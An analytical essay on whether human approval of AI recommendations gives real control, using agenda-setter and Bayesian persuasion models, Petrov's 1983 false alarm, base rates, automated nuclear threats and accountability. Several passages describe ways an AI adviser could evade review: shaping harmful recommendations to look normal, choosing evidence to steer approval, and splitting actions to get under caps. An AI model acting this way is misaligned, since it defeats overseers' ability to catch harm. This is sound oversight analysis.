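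Greater capability also makes a flawed check less reliable. Suppose the official approves any plan in which they can find no mistake, and the system searches millions of plans for one the official will approve. It may well find plans that pass because their mistakes are hard to see. A weaker system that considered only a dozen plans would be less likely to find such a plan. The official, applying the same test just as carefully, would therefore approve more bad plans from the stronger system.

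### The redundancy dilemma

Relins and Birks study policing, where forces are adopting general-purpose AI to summarise evidence and draft assessments. They think human review made sense for older tools built for a single task. A risk-scoring tool produces a number with a known error rate, and the officer can add knowledge of the case that the tool lacks without having to check how the tool works. A language model, by contrast, produces the analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently. They conclude that a police force cannot have both the saving in labour and the safety of human judgment, because a reviewer who can do this makes the system redundant and one who cannot adds no real check. They want forces to pause operational use until researchers have developed ways to evaluate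 these systems for particular police tasks.

The dilemma is older than language models. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, observed that people who used large systems had to either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Rosenberg added that incomprehensibility depends on who is looking and for what purpose. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it.

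This stark version of the dilemma leaves out several things a reviewer can do. A reviewer who has not spent three days deriving an analysis may still be able to derive it, and checking it often takes less time than producing it. If an AI system summarises a 400-page case file and gives a page number for every claim, an officer can look up the pages in an afternoon. The officer may also know something that is not in the file, such as that a witness moved house last month. Relins and Birks accept this kind of contribution for single-task tools, and an officer can still make it when the output is prose.

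But quick checks have a serious weakness. Looking up the cited pages exposes false statements but not omissions. If the summary leaves out the one interview that supports the suspect's alibi, every reference in it may still be correct. Relins and Birks similarly argue that an analysis can mislead as a whole even when no single element is wrong. They also cite tests by Rein (2025) in which AI-written code passed its automatic checks but was often unfit for use. Software is one of the easier things to check mechanically, so police assessments are unlikely to do better.

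A police force could also redo a sample of its AI-written summaries. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and officers redo 50 of the 1,000 from the original files. The force still avoids 95% of the work. The officers have about a 40% chance of finding at least one bad summary, and after a year of sampling they would have a fair estimate of the error rate. But on average they would catch only one in 20 of the bad summaries. Sampling therefore helps a force decide whether to use the system at all, but is a poor way to stop a particular rare and disastrous mistake.

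The dilemma is strongest for work where the main danger is an omission, or where errors are rare and severe. It is often false for a mathematical result or a summary with references.

### An agenda setter and an approver

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, analyses the power of whoever writes the proposal. In their model, one party, the agenda setter, makes a single proposal, and the other can accept it or keep the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal later applied the model to school budgets in Oregon, where officials proposed a figure and voters could only approve or reject it.

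Suppose a ministry spends 10 million euros on controlling cattle disease, and the official who must approve any change to that budget would ideally spend 40 million. The official dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and so accepts any proposal that is no further from 40 million than the current budget is, which means anything from 10 to 70 million. A setter who wants 65 million can therefore propose it and get it.

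The official gains a little, because the budget's distance from the ideal falls from 30 to 25. A budget of 40 would have reduced it to zero. Had the setter wanted 90, the highest proposal that could pass would have been 70, which would have left the official no better off than before. This can happen without bad intentions. A system might recommend 65 simply because its developers trained it only to minimise infections, regardless of cost.

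For a status quo $q$ below the official's ideal of 40, the highest budget that passes is

$$2 \times 40 - q = 80 - q.$$

If current spending were 30, the setter could get no more than 50 approved, but if it were zero, the setter could get up to 80. The worse the status quo, the more an approver will accept to escape it. A veto therefore constrains the adviser least in an emergency, when doing nothing is most harmful. The approver also has the least time then to look for alternatives.

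The model assumes that the setter knows what the official will accept and makes only one proposal, and that the official can see where the proposal lies but cannot amend it. Under those conditions the veto gives the official real protection, because the result can be no worse than the status quo and a setter who wants 90 can get only 70.

The guarantee fails when the official cannot tell what the proposal would do. Suppose a plan's true cost, including compensation to farmers that will fall due later, is equally likely to be 50 or 85, and the official cannot tell which. On average the plan is 27.5 from the ideal, compared with 30 for the status quo, so it is sensible to approve it. But half the time the official will have approved a budget of 85, which is 45 from the ideal and worse than no change. If the expensive plan cost 95, the average distance would be 32.5, and the official would do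 better to refuse. Refusing would also block the plan costing 50, which would have been a large improvement.

An approver in this position can no longer be sure that each approved plan beats the status quo. They can judge the adviser's proposals only on average, and that judgment is no better than their estimate of how often the adviser's plans are the expensive kind.

### Truthful evidence that someone has chosen

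In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter controls the proposal. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow instead gave the adviser control over the evidence, and asked how much influence the adviser gains if every reported fact is true.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge knows this. The judge regards a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, and so convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no further evidence, each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, so the judge acquits all of them.

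The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its result truthfully. A perfect investigation would identify the guilty and bring 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate one that implicates every guilty defendant and 30 of the innocent ones.

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
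| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions out of 100 cases, twice as many as a perfect investigation would have produced. The judge is right in 70 cases, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence would also have been right in 70 cases, so the evidence did not improve the judge's accuracy.

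The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions. Only 30 defendants are guilty, honest evidence does not change that number, and the judge would not convict unless at least half of those convicted were guilty.

The result is striking because the prosecutor never fools the judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and correctly infers the probability of guilt every time. The judge may refuse any conviction, and would do no worse by refusing all 60. An AI system could have the same influence over the agriculture official by choosing which blood tests to run. If 30 of 100 herds were infected, and the official approved a cull whenever infection was at least 50% likely, the system could get approval to cull 60 herds by choosing suitably imprecise tests.

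The argument rests on demanding assumptions: the prosecutor can design any investigation, knows the judge's threshold, and cares only about convictions, and the judge has no other evidence. An adviser that also cared about accuracy would choose more informative tests. But some of the assumptions favor the judge. The prosecutor cannot hide an unfavorable result, while a real adviser often can. A judge who knew that a test had taken place could count a missing result against the prosecution, but an official may not know which analyses a system ran and left out.

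### Formal and real authority

The judge in that example considers every case, but in large organisations the person with the right to decide often knows nothing about the matter. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a boss can choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and a subordinate does so with probability $e$. A boss who has this information picks the project the boss likes best, worth $B$. A boss without it follows an informed subordinate's recommendation, which is worth $\alpha B$ to the boss. The number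 $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. If neither of them is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of studying the projects, the boss can expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

Suppose the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%. The boss has formal authority over every decision, but the boss's own judgment settles only 10%. The subordinate's settles 81%, and in the remaining 9% nothing happens. If the best project is worth 100 and their interests agree closely, with $\alpha$ at 0.8, the boss can expect 74.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the boss can expect 26.2. The rules are the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the subordinate's aims.

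The model also explains why a boss may stop trying to understand the projects. Raising the boss's chance of being informed is worth $B(1-\alpha e)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, each extra percentage point is worth 0.6% of $B$ if the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 0.28% if the subordinate is informed 90% of the time. As the subordinate gets better informed, the boss has less reason to study the projects and can rationally spend the time on something else. Real authority then moves to the subordinate without anyone changing the rules or neglecting a duty. An AI system that is well informed about nearly everything would give its users very little reason to learn enough to overrule it.

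Aghion and Tirole assume that the recommended project is always better for the boss than nothing, so it makes sense for the boss to follow the recommendation blindly, even when $\alpha$ is low. This is the hardest assumption to carry over to AI, because the main reason for wanting a veto is that some recommendations may be harmful. A boss who could not tell which ones were harmful would again have to choose between approving everything and refusing everything. Formal authority still has some value in the model, because the boss overrules the subordinate whenever the boss is informed. That value depends on how often the boss is informed and how far their interests diverge.

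### Ways to regain control

Each model gives one party a monopoly, over the proposals, the evidence or the knowledge. An approver can regain some control by breaking it.

Rival advisers are the obvious way. Suppose a second adviser, who wants to spend only 20 on cattle disease, may also make a proposal. The official prefers 20, which is 20 away from the ideal, to the first adviser's 65, which is 25 away. The first adviser must then offer something below 60, the second must respond, and the bidding moves towards 40. Competition also improves the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that when two advisers have directly opposed interests and each can commission any test, the judge ends up fully informed. A defence lawyer has a reason to investigate the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor left at exactly 50%, and testing stops only when neither side can gain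 by removing more doubt. (Proposals for debate between AI advisers rely on a similar idea.)

The rivals must have different goals. Two copies of the same system that favour 65 will both propose 65, and the official learns nothing from their agreement. Systems from different developers may also share training data and blind spots. When rivals disagree about something the official cannot evaluate, the official still has to decide which to believe. The models leave out this step, because in them the approver correctly interprets whatever evidence appears.

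An official can also ask for more options, or for the ones the system discarded. In the agenda-setter model, a right to amend would end the setter's power, since the official would replace 65 with 40. American presidents had no such right over the nuclear war plan during an attack. But asking the same adviser for a longer list may not help. A setter who wants 65 could add budgets of 5 and 69 to the menu, and the official would still choose 65 because it is the closest of the three to 40. To get 40, the official has to know enough to ask for it, or to set a requirement that rules out 65, such as a ceiling on cost. Each request also takes time, which gives the adviser an advantage if the deadline is Friday.

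An approver can make better decisions by fixing the criteria in advance. Suppose the judge announces that nobody will be convicted unless they are at least 75% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor's imprecise investigation now produces no convictions. The prosecutor's best option is to design a more precise one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones. The judge then convicts 40 people and is right in 90 of the 100 cases instead of 70. This improvement comes only from refusing to act on weak evidence, since the judge has learned nothing new about investigating crimes. For this to work, the prosecutor must believe that the judge will keep to the rule, even when a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty and convicting would be the better guess.

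Before the next outbreak, the agriculture ministry could similarly set a maximum budget, list the tests that any forecast must pass, and require the system to report every result. Officials would then judge the standard when there is no outbreak, rather than a polished recommendation while infected farms are in the news.

However, a standard protects only what its writers thought to include. Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including the country's survival. Rosenberg described a more ordinary version, in which designers leave out the parts of a problem that are hard to express in a program, and the finished system handles only the rest. An official who checks a recommendation against such criteria may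 apply them correctly and still approve a plan that the ministry would have rejected if anyone had thought of the missing criterion.

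## The view that refusing is a useful brake without understanding

An approver who cannot change the options or test the evidence can still refuse. People who defend the veto as a brake think this power improves outcomes, because noticing that something may be badly wrong takes less knowledge than working out what would be right.

Suppose the AI system recommends that the agriculture official cull every herd in the region by tonight. The official can't follow the epidemic model, but may know other relevant facts. Only two outbreaks in 40 years have been bad enough to need such a cull. A vet mentioned on Monday that a laboratory had mixed up some samples, and the system has no record of this. Killing 80,000 cattle because of nine infected farms seems out of proportion. A cull is irreversible, whereas the ministry can lift a ban on movement next week. A second laboratory will report on Thursday,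 so waiting would bring new evidence.

None of these reasons depends on the system's own claims. An official who refuses for one of these reasons has evaluated the recommendation, if only crudely. The dispute is over whether crude evaluation prevents enough harm to make up for the good recommendations it blocks.

### Petrov's decision in September 1983

The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a set of satellites for detecting American missile launches. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. Oko was also new, having entered combat duty in 1982 after years of trouble with its software and spacecraft (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status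 of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that a siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability at its highest level. The computers soon reported four more missiles and changed the alert to "missile strike". According to the Sun Journal, 120 officers and technicians jumped up and looked towards his post, and he shouted into an intercom that they should get back to work. His orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right.

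The cause was probably sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor to look like rocket exhaust. Petrov knew none of this when he made his decision.

He later said his main reason was that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, since he expected any American attack to be massive. He also distrusted the new system. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which he found too good to be true. Operators watching monitors told him they had seen no missiles, although he was supposed to go by the computer. In GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he called the decision more a matter of gut feeling than logic, and recalled telling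 himself that he would not be the cause of a third world war.

These accounts are not entirely consistent. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, notes that in some interviews the operators' reports helped him decide, while in others the rules forbade him to use them. GBH also says he checked other satellites, whose data seemed to confirm the strike.

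RFE/RL gives one more reason, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. But Petrov could not have learned much from this when he made his decision, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Forden and colleagues explain that the Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, while the satellites were supposed to give 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes, then, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles had been launched. Petrov decided within about five minutes by GBH's account, and within two by one of his own.

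The lack of radar detections became evidence only while he waited, and even then it was imperfect. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, notes that the network had gaps to the north and north-west. Its designers wanted to detect a massive attack, which could not have avoided every radar, but five missiles might have. The small number of missiles therefore made the lack of detections less reassuring, even though it also made the alarm less plausible.

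Writers on the incident disagree about how much depended on Petrov. PIR Center argues that judging the alarm was not his job, because a higher command centre would have compared it with other sensors. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union never made launching on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) its main plan, while Blair (2014), an American expert on nuclear command, wrote that it adopted this policy. If Podvig is right, Petrov's decision mattered less than the legend suggests, but it was also safer, because Soviet forces expected to be able to retaliate after an attack. If Blair is right, the decision may have prevented a war, but it would have done far more harm if the missiles had been real.

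Petrov's success is also a single case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* warns against extrapolating from it, since nobody knows how often warning systems worked well and raised no false alarm. A better argument for the brake is that base rates made Petrov's choice reasonable given what he knew.

### Why a warning is usually false

Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds at 50-50. On an ordinary night that would be far too high. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a surprise attack has a chance of 1 in 100,000 on any given night, that the system always detects a real attack, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 night in 200. Over 100,000 nights, one would expect about 500 false alarms and one real attack. A warning would therefore be real about once in 501 times, or 0.2% of the time. In general, if $p$ is the chance of an attack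 and $w$ the chance of a false alarm on a night without one, the probability that a warning is real is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)w}.$$

A leader can use this result with only a rough idea of how often attacks and false alarms happen, and no knowledge of infrared sensors.

The calculation can also include Petrov's observation that the warning showed only five missiles. Suppose 2% of real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and 90% of false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five then divides the odds of a real attack by 45.

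| Chance of an attack that night | Chance that a warning is real | Chance if it shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 8% |

The probability of attack in the first column matters a great deal, and nobody can estimate it by counting past attacks. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this probability as a degree of belief, and two well-informed leaders might hold very different ones. The lower rows represent a crisis, when the base rate gives much less reason to doubt a warning. The second clue, the number of missiles, can also fail. The false alarm of November 1979 showed a massive attack, so counting missiles would have made it look more credible.

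Even a fairly high probability of a real attack may not justify launching, because a mistaken launch starts a war that nobody can undo. If $H$ is the harm of launching on a false alarm and $B$ the benefit of launching promptly in a real attack instead of retaliating later, a leader should launch only if the odds of a real attack exceed $H/B$. On the ordinary night, $B$ would have to be about 500 times $H$. Even at a 17% probability of attack, it would have to be about five times $H$, which is hard to believe, since a prompt launch does not stop the missiles already on their way. Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, modeled the warning system in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* and found that accidental war is significantly more likely if the United States launches on warning than if it waits until it is under attack.

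The same reasoning does not justify ignoring warnings. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* discusses the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, before which American analysts misread the Japanese fleet's radio silence. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the consequences were grave. An alert at Pearl Harbor would have done little harm if no attack had come, so even a small probability could justify one. Although a low base rate is a good reason to refuse an irreversible act, it is a much weaker reason to refuse a precaution that does little harm if it proves unnecessary.

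### When waiting is safe

Waiting was attractive in 1983 because a false alarm would become obvious within half an hour. In many other decisions, the evidence takes longer to arrive and the harm grows in the meantime. If ten farms have cattle disease and the number doubles every four days, about 34 farms will be infected after a week. An official's decision to refuse vaccination until the evidence is clear also can't be reversed, because the ministry can't recover the week or the herds.

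Delay is most useful when the official knows what new evidence it will bring, and when. Waiting two days for the second laboratory may be worth a few more infected farms. Waiting because the forecast feels wrong, with no test on the way, merely gives the disease time to spread. (Lawyers sometimes value delay for other reasons, as friction that the law requires.)

An organisation can make refusal safer by deciding in advance what follows it. The ministry could rule that a refusal automatically triggers a temporary ban on moving cattle. The ban would cost farmers money, but it would slow the disease while officials look for more evidence. Similarly, a country whose submarines can survive an attack can more safely delay acting on a warning it doubts. These preparations may improve outcomes more than any skill at spotting errors, because they reduce the harm a mistake causes.

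Rivals can make delay more dangerous. A commander who takes ten minutes to check a proposed strike may lose to one whose systems act in seconds. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that an adversary that automates its forces can leave a military little choice but to do the same. Both sides might prefer that both keep human checks, but each has a reason to drop its own if it expects the other to. A reviewer's willingness to refuse does little against this pressure, because the organisation may replace the reviewer with someone quicker or remove the human check altogether.

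### When errors look normal and good advice looks strange

Someone with no knowledge of satellite optics could notice that Petrov's alarm was odd. But on 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the Northern Lights. Forden and colleagues reconstructed its flight and found that its speed, altitude, the spent stage trailing behind it and the moment it shed its nosecone all resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

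A single rocket could conceivably have started a war, even though it was heading away from Russia and Petrov's rule would have ruled out an attack. It crossed the path that missiles would take from the main American fields to Moscow, where a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and reportedly lasted about ten minutes. Western analysts believe that Russia's leaders were reassured mainly by satellites, which detected no launches from the American fields. This independent channel helped where a rough sense of what an attack looks like would have been a poor guide. Even two channels can fail together, however. RAND warns that some events, such as the launch of a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, could produce genuine-looking signals on both satellites and radars.

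The opposite problem arises when good advice looks wrong. When the program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional Go players thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. As the adviser gets better at finding things people have missed, more of its good proposals will look odd.

The earlier model of 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them harmful, gives a sense of the size of these effects. Approving everything yielded a total of 490. Suppose the official now refuses every recommendation that looks odd, with these illustrative rates:

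| The system's recommendations | Harmful ones that look odd | Good ones that look odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 60% | 3% | 760.3 |
| Inventive | 60% | 20% | 592 |
| Inventive, and shaped to look normal | 10% | 20% | 342 |

The official does well with the conventional system and still beats blanket approval with the inventive one, despite refusing 198 good recommendations. This supports the brake more strongly than its critics usually acknowledge. The official does worse than blanket approval only in the last row, where most harmful recommendations no longer look odd.

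A system can end up in the last row without anyone intending to deceive the official. If developers train it on which recommendations officials approved, it may learn to avoid whatever officials tend to refuse. Sometimes that will be the harm itself, but often it will be the surprising number or unfamiliar option that would have revealed the harm. Petrov's success with a faulty sensor is weak evidence about how people would do against a system that learns from approvals, because the sunlight on clouds that triggered his false alarm did not adapt to what officers found convincing.

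### Threats that work better without a human

A veto can also be a disadvantage because other people know about it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a state that threatens a nuclear-armed opponent. Carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation, so the opponent may expect the leader to back down. If the state hands the launch to a computer, the opponent can no longer count on this. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the state to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car while racing towards the other driver.

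*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether a nuclear threat is more credible when no human decides whether to carry it out. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was 20% when it was automated and 10.9% when Putin would decide. A second public survey, with less emphatic wording, again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was not statistically significant.

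Results were mixed among the 117 members of Parliament, who were about nine points less willing to defy the automated threat but thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at just under 40%. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Participants in the surveys learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and an unproven threat would probably be less persuasive.

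Still, the argument is a serious objection to the claim that a human brake always makes its owner better off. It also supports the idea that the brake works, since removing the human strengthens a threat only if people expect a human to refuse. Removing the human is also very risky. At an illustrative rate of one false alarm in 200 nights, a system that launched on any warning would have about a 14% chance of launching by mistake during a 30-day crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this kind of error with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars in minutes but prices recovered. They do not recommend automated launch and suggest international agreements to limit it. Even Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if its leaders died, left the launch to an officer in a bunker.

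### Limits on whole classes of action

Such an agreement differs from a veto because governments rule out a class of action in advance, so nobody has to judge a particular warning when it arrives. The people who write the limit need to know how bad that kind of action could be, but not whether a given recommendation is sound.

Limits are particularly useful when harm builds up through many small approvals. Suppose the ministry employs 100 field inspectors, and every week the AI system recommends replacing one with remote sensors. Each recommendation saves money and slightly improves the forecasts. An official who judges them one at a time might reasonably approve them all, and after two years nobody would be left to count sick cattle independently. The base rate of disaster from losing one inspector is practically zero, the proposal looks normal, and the ministry could always hire the person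 back. The considerations that supported Petrov's refusal all favour approval here. A rule that the ministry must keep at least 70 inspectors would stop the 31st cut, even if the official saw nothing wrong with it.

Torges describes similar limits for military AI, borrowed partly from nuclear command. One restricts how much of the force any single commander or system can control, which limits the damage from a mistake or a hacked system. Another requires more than one party to approve a major use of force. Torges also wants to preserve refusal on narrow grounds such as legality. A soldier may refuse an order to shoot prisoners without understanding the general's strategy, because the law forbids all orders of that kind.

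The drawback is that a limit blocks good actions as well as bad ones. A cap on culling would block a large cull even in the one outbreak that required it. A system that may not cull more than 500 cattle at a time could also recommend 20 culls of 490, so the ministry would need to cap the total as well. Limits, like criteria fixed in advance, protect only against dangers that someone foresaw. If Petrov had followed his orders to report a warning, he would have passed on a false alarm. A person deciding case by case can notice something that a rule's writers did not expect. It therefore makes sense to use limits for harms that people can describe beforehand and a veto for surprises.

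Exceptions are the hardest part to design. If the official who wants the large cull can also waive the cap, an AI system that persuades them to approve the cull can probably persuade them to waive the cap too. Giving someone else the power to waive the cap helps, provided that person has separate information and is willing to say no. According to Torges, commanders have good reason to adopt safeguards against hackers and faulty systems, because these protect their own control, but they often resist safeguards that would restrain them.

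## The view that a person must answer for the decision

Some people value the veto even where it doesn't improve outcomes. They think that when a government destroys a farmer's herd or refuses someone a pension, a person should have to answer for the decision, no matter who or what worked out that it was right. People who call the veto empty and people who defend it as a brake, by contrast, both judge it by its effect on outcomes.

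Suppose the agriculture official approves a cull, and tests later show that most of the slaughtered cattle were healthy. The farmers want to know who is responsible. Punishing the AI system would mean nothing to them, and its developer may be a contractor in another country. The official signed the order, so farmers, journalists and courts have someone to question. An official who expects such questions may take more care.

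The official can also show the farmers respect before the cull by hearing their objections and explaining the decision. A farmer about to lose a herd built up over 30 years may want a person to do this, even if the decision will not change.

The broadest argument is about power. Voters can remove a minister who relied on an AI system during an outbreak, but they cannot vote out the system itself. They don't have to understand epidemiology to do this, since they can judge the government by how the outbreak went. As long as people have the final say, they also keep the right to stop using the system.

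The right to vote out a minister is worth less if the next one has no alternative to the same system. When a ministry has dismissed its epidemiologists and only one system can do the forecasts, an election changes little except who signs the decisions. The legal scholars Calo and Citron argue that as agencies come to depend on automated decisions, they lose the expertise and flexibility that justified their authority. Keeping power with people who can be removed therefore requires expert staff and rival suppliers as well as a veto.

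### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons a regulator might want a person involved in an automated decision. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which reasons they have in mind, so it is impossible to tell whether the person is succeeding. The last column of the table applies their list to an approver who cannot evaluate the recommendation.

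| Role | Purpose | Does it require understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt the output to the case | Yes, at least of the part in question |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | Enough to recognise the failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Yes, if the reasons are to be the real ones |
| Dignitary | Respect the people affected | Disputed |
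| Accountability | Carry liability or blame | Not to receive blame, but to deserve it |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | No |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Of the users more than of the recommendation |

One person often fills several roles. A doctor who reviews a treatment plan can correct it, explain it to the patient and be held liable for it. The doctor may also know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse the blood transfusion that the system's risk estimate assumes. The doctor can then correct the plan without knowing how the system produced its estimate.

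The justificatory role is easier to fake. The official can tell the farmers that the cull protects neighbouring herds, but if the official cannot follow the forecast, this may have little to do with why the system chose their farms. Crootof and colleagues call such an explanation little more than a rationalisation after the fact. They also cite an experiment by Martin and Waldman in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A human presence could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons are accurate. (Where the data came from affected people's views far more than who or what decided.)

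The dispute over dignity is about what a person adds merely by being a person. On a strong version of the argument, a significant decision made by a machine reduces someone to a data record, and a human decision-maker prevents this. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called that view "neo-Luddite". In a weaker version, the human matters for what they do, such as hearing an objection or noticing an unusual circumstance. The weaker version seems more convincing, because a farmer gains little from an official who listens politely but cannot act on what the farmer says. But dignity then depends largely on the same abilities a person needs to correct or justify a decision.

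### Legitimacy without comprehension

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher considers how rule by algorithm affects political legitimacy, roughly a government's right to make binding decisions. He accepts that algorithms might decide better than humans, but argues that good results are not enough, because people should be able to take part in and understand the decision procedures they live under. He draws on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them.

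Danaher distinguishes systems that people don't know about from systems that they know about but cannot understand. Disclosure helps with the first kind, but he is more pessimistic about the second, and doubts that human review will remain an adequate remedy as the systems become more complex.

His argument gives an uninformed veto less support than its defenders might hope. The official takes part in the decision without understanding it, and the farmers neither take part in it nor understand it. A defender could reply that people already accept decisions they cannot follow. Most voters do not understand the models used to set interest rates, but they may still regard the central bank's decisions as legitimate because an elected parliament gave the bank its task and can change the law.

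This is a good reply, but parliament can also hire economists to challenge the bank's reasoning. If no available expert could challenge an AI system's reasoning, legitimacy would have to rest almost entirely on parliament's permission to use it. Some people will find that enough for forecasting cattle disease but not for sending someone to prison. In either case, the official's signature on each recommendation adds little to the permission parliament has already given.

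### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an account of control that does not require a person to approve each action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) takes its title from a phrase that diplomats and campaigners used in debates about autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
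- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and its possible effects, and who appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Suppose the ministry wants to stop the disease without ruining small farms. The system tracks that concern if it changes its recommendation when given evidence that a cull would bankrupt 200 of those farms. A system that only minimises infections doesn't track the concern, even if a person signs off on its recommendation.

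Tracing fails in a different way. The official knows that the farmers may blame them but has little idea how the forecasts go wrong. An engineer at the developer knows where the forecasts are unreliable but has never thought of themselves as answerable to farmers. Together they meet the requirements for tracing, but one person has to meet them all. The ministry could teach the official what tests have shown about the system's limits, or make the scientist who ran those tests formally responsible for its use.

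Neither remedy would let anyone evaluate a particular recommendation. Tracing requires a person to understand the system's abilities and likely effects, which is a lower standard. On this account, people can have meaningful control of a system without being able to judge its individual recommendations, and having an official approve every recommendation does not guarantee that control.

It is hard to confirm that a very capable system responds to the right reasons. The ministry can test the system on past outbreaks where experts agree about what should have happened. For recommendations that no expert can judge, the ministry has to assume that the system responds to the same reasons as it did in the tests.

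### Blame without control

Critics of the accountability argument point out that it is much easier to blame an approver than to give them control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

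Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let one helmsman transfer steering to another station without either noticing. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

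The captain at least chose the mode and commanded the crew. An official who approves a forecast they cannot check may have even less influence on what goes wrong, though their name is on the order. American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

Blame can also make the approver's decisions worse. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Let $b_r$ be the blame for refusing a good recommendation and $b_a$ the blame for approving a harmful one. An official who wants to avoid blame will refuse only when the probability of harm exceeds

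$$\frac{b_r}{b_r+b_a}.$$

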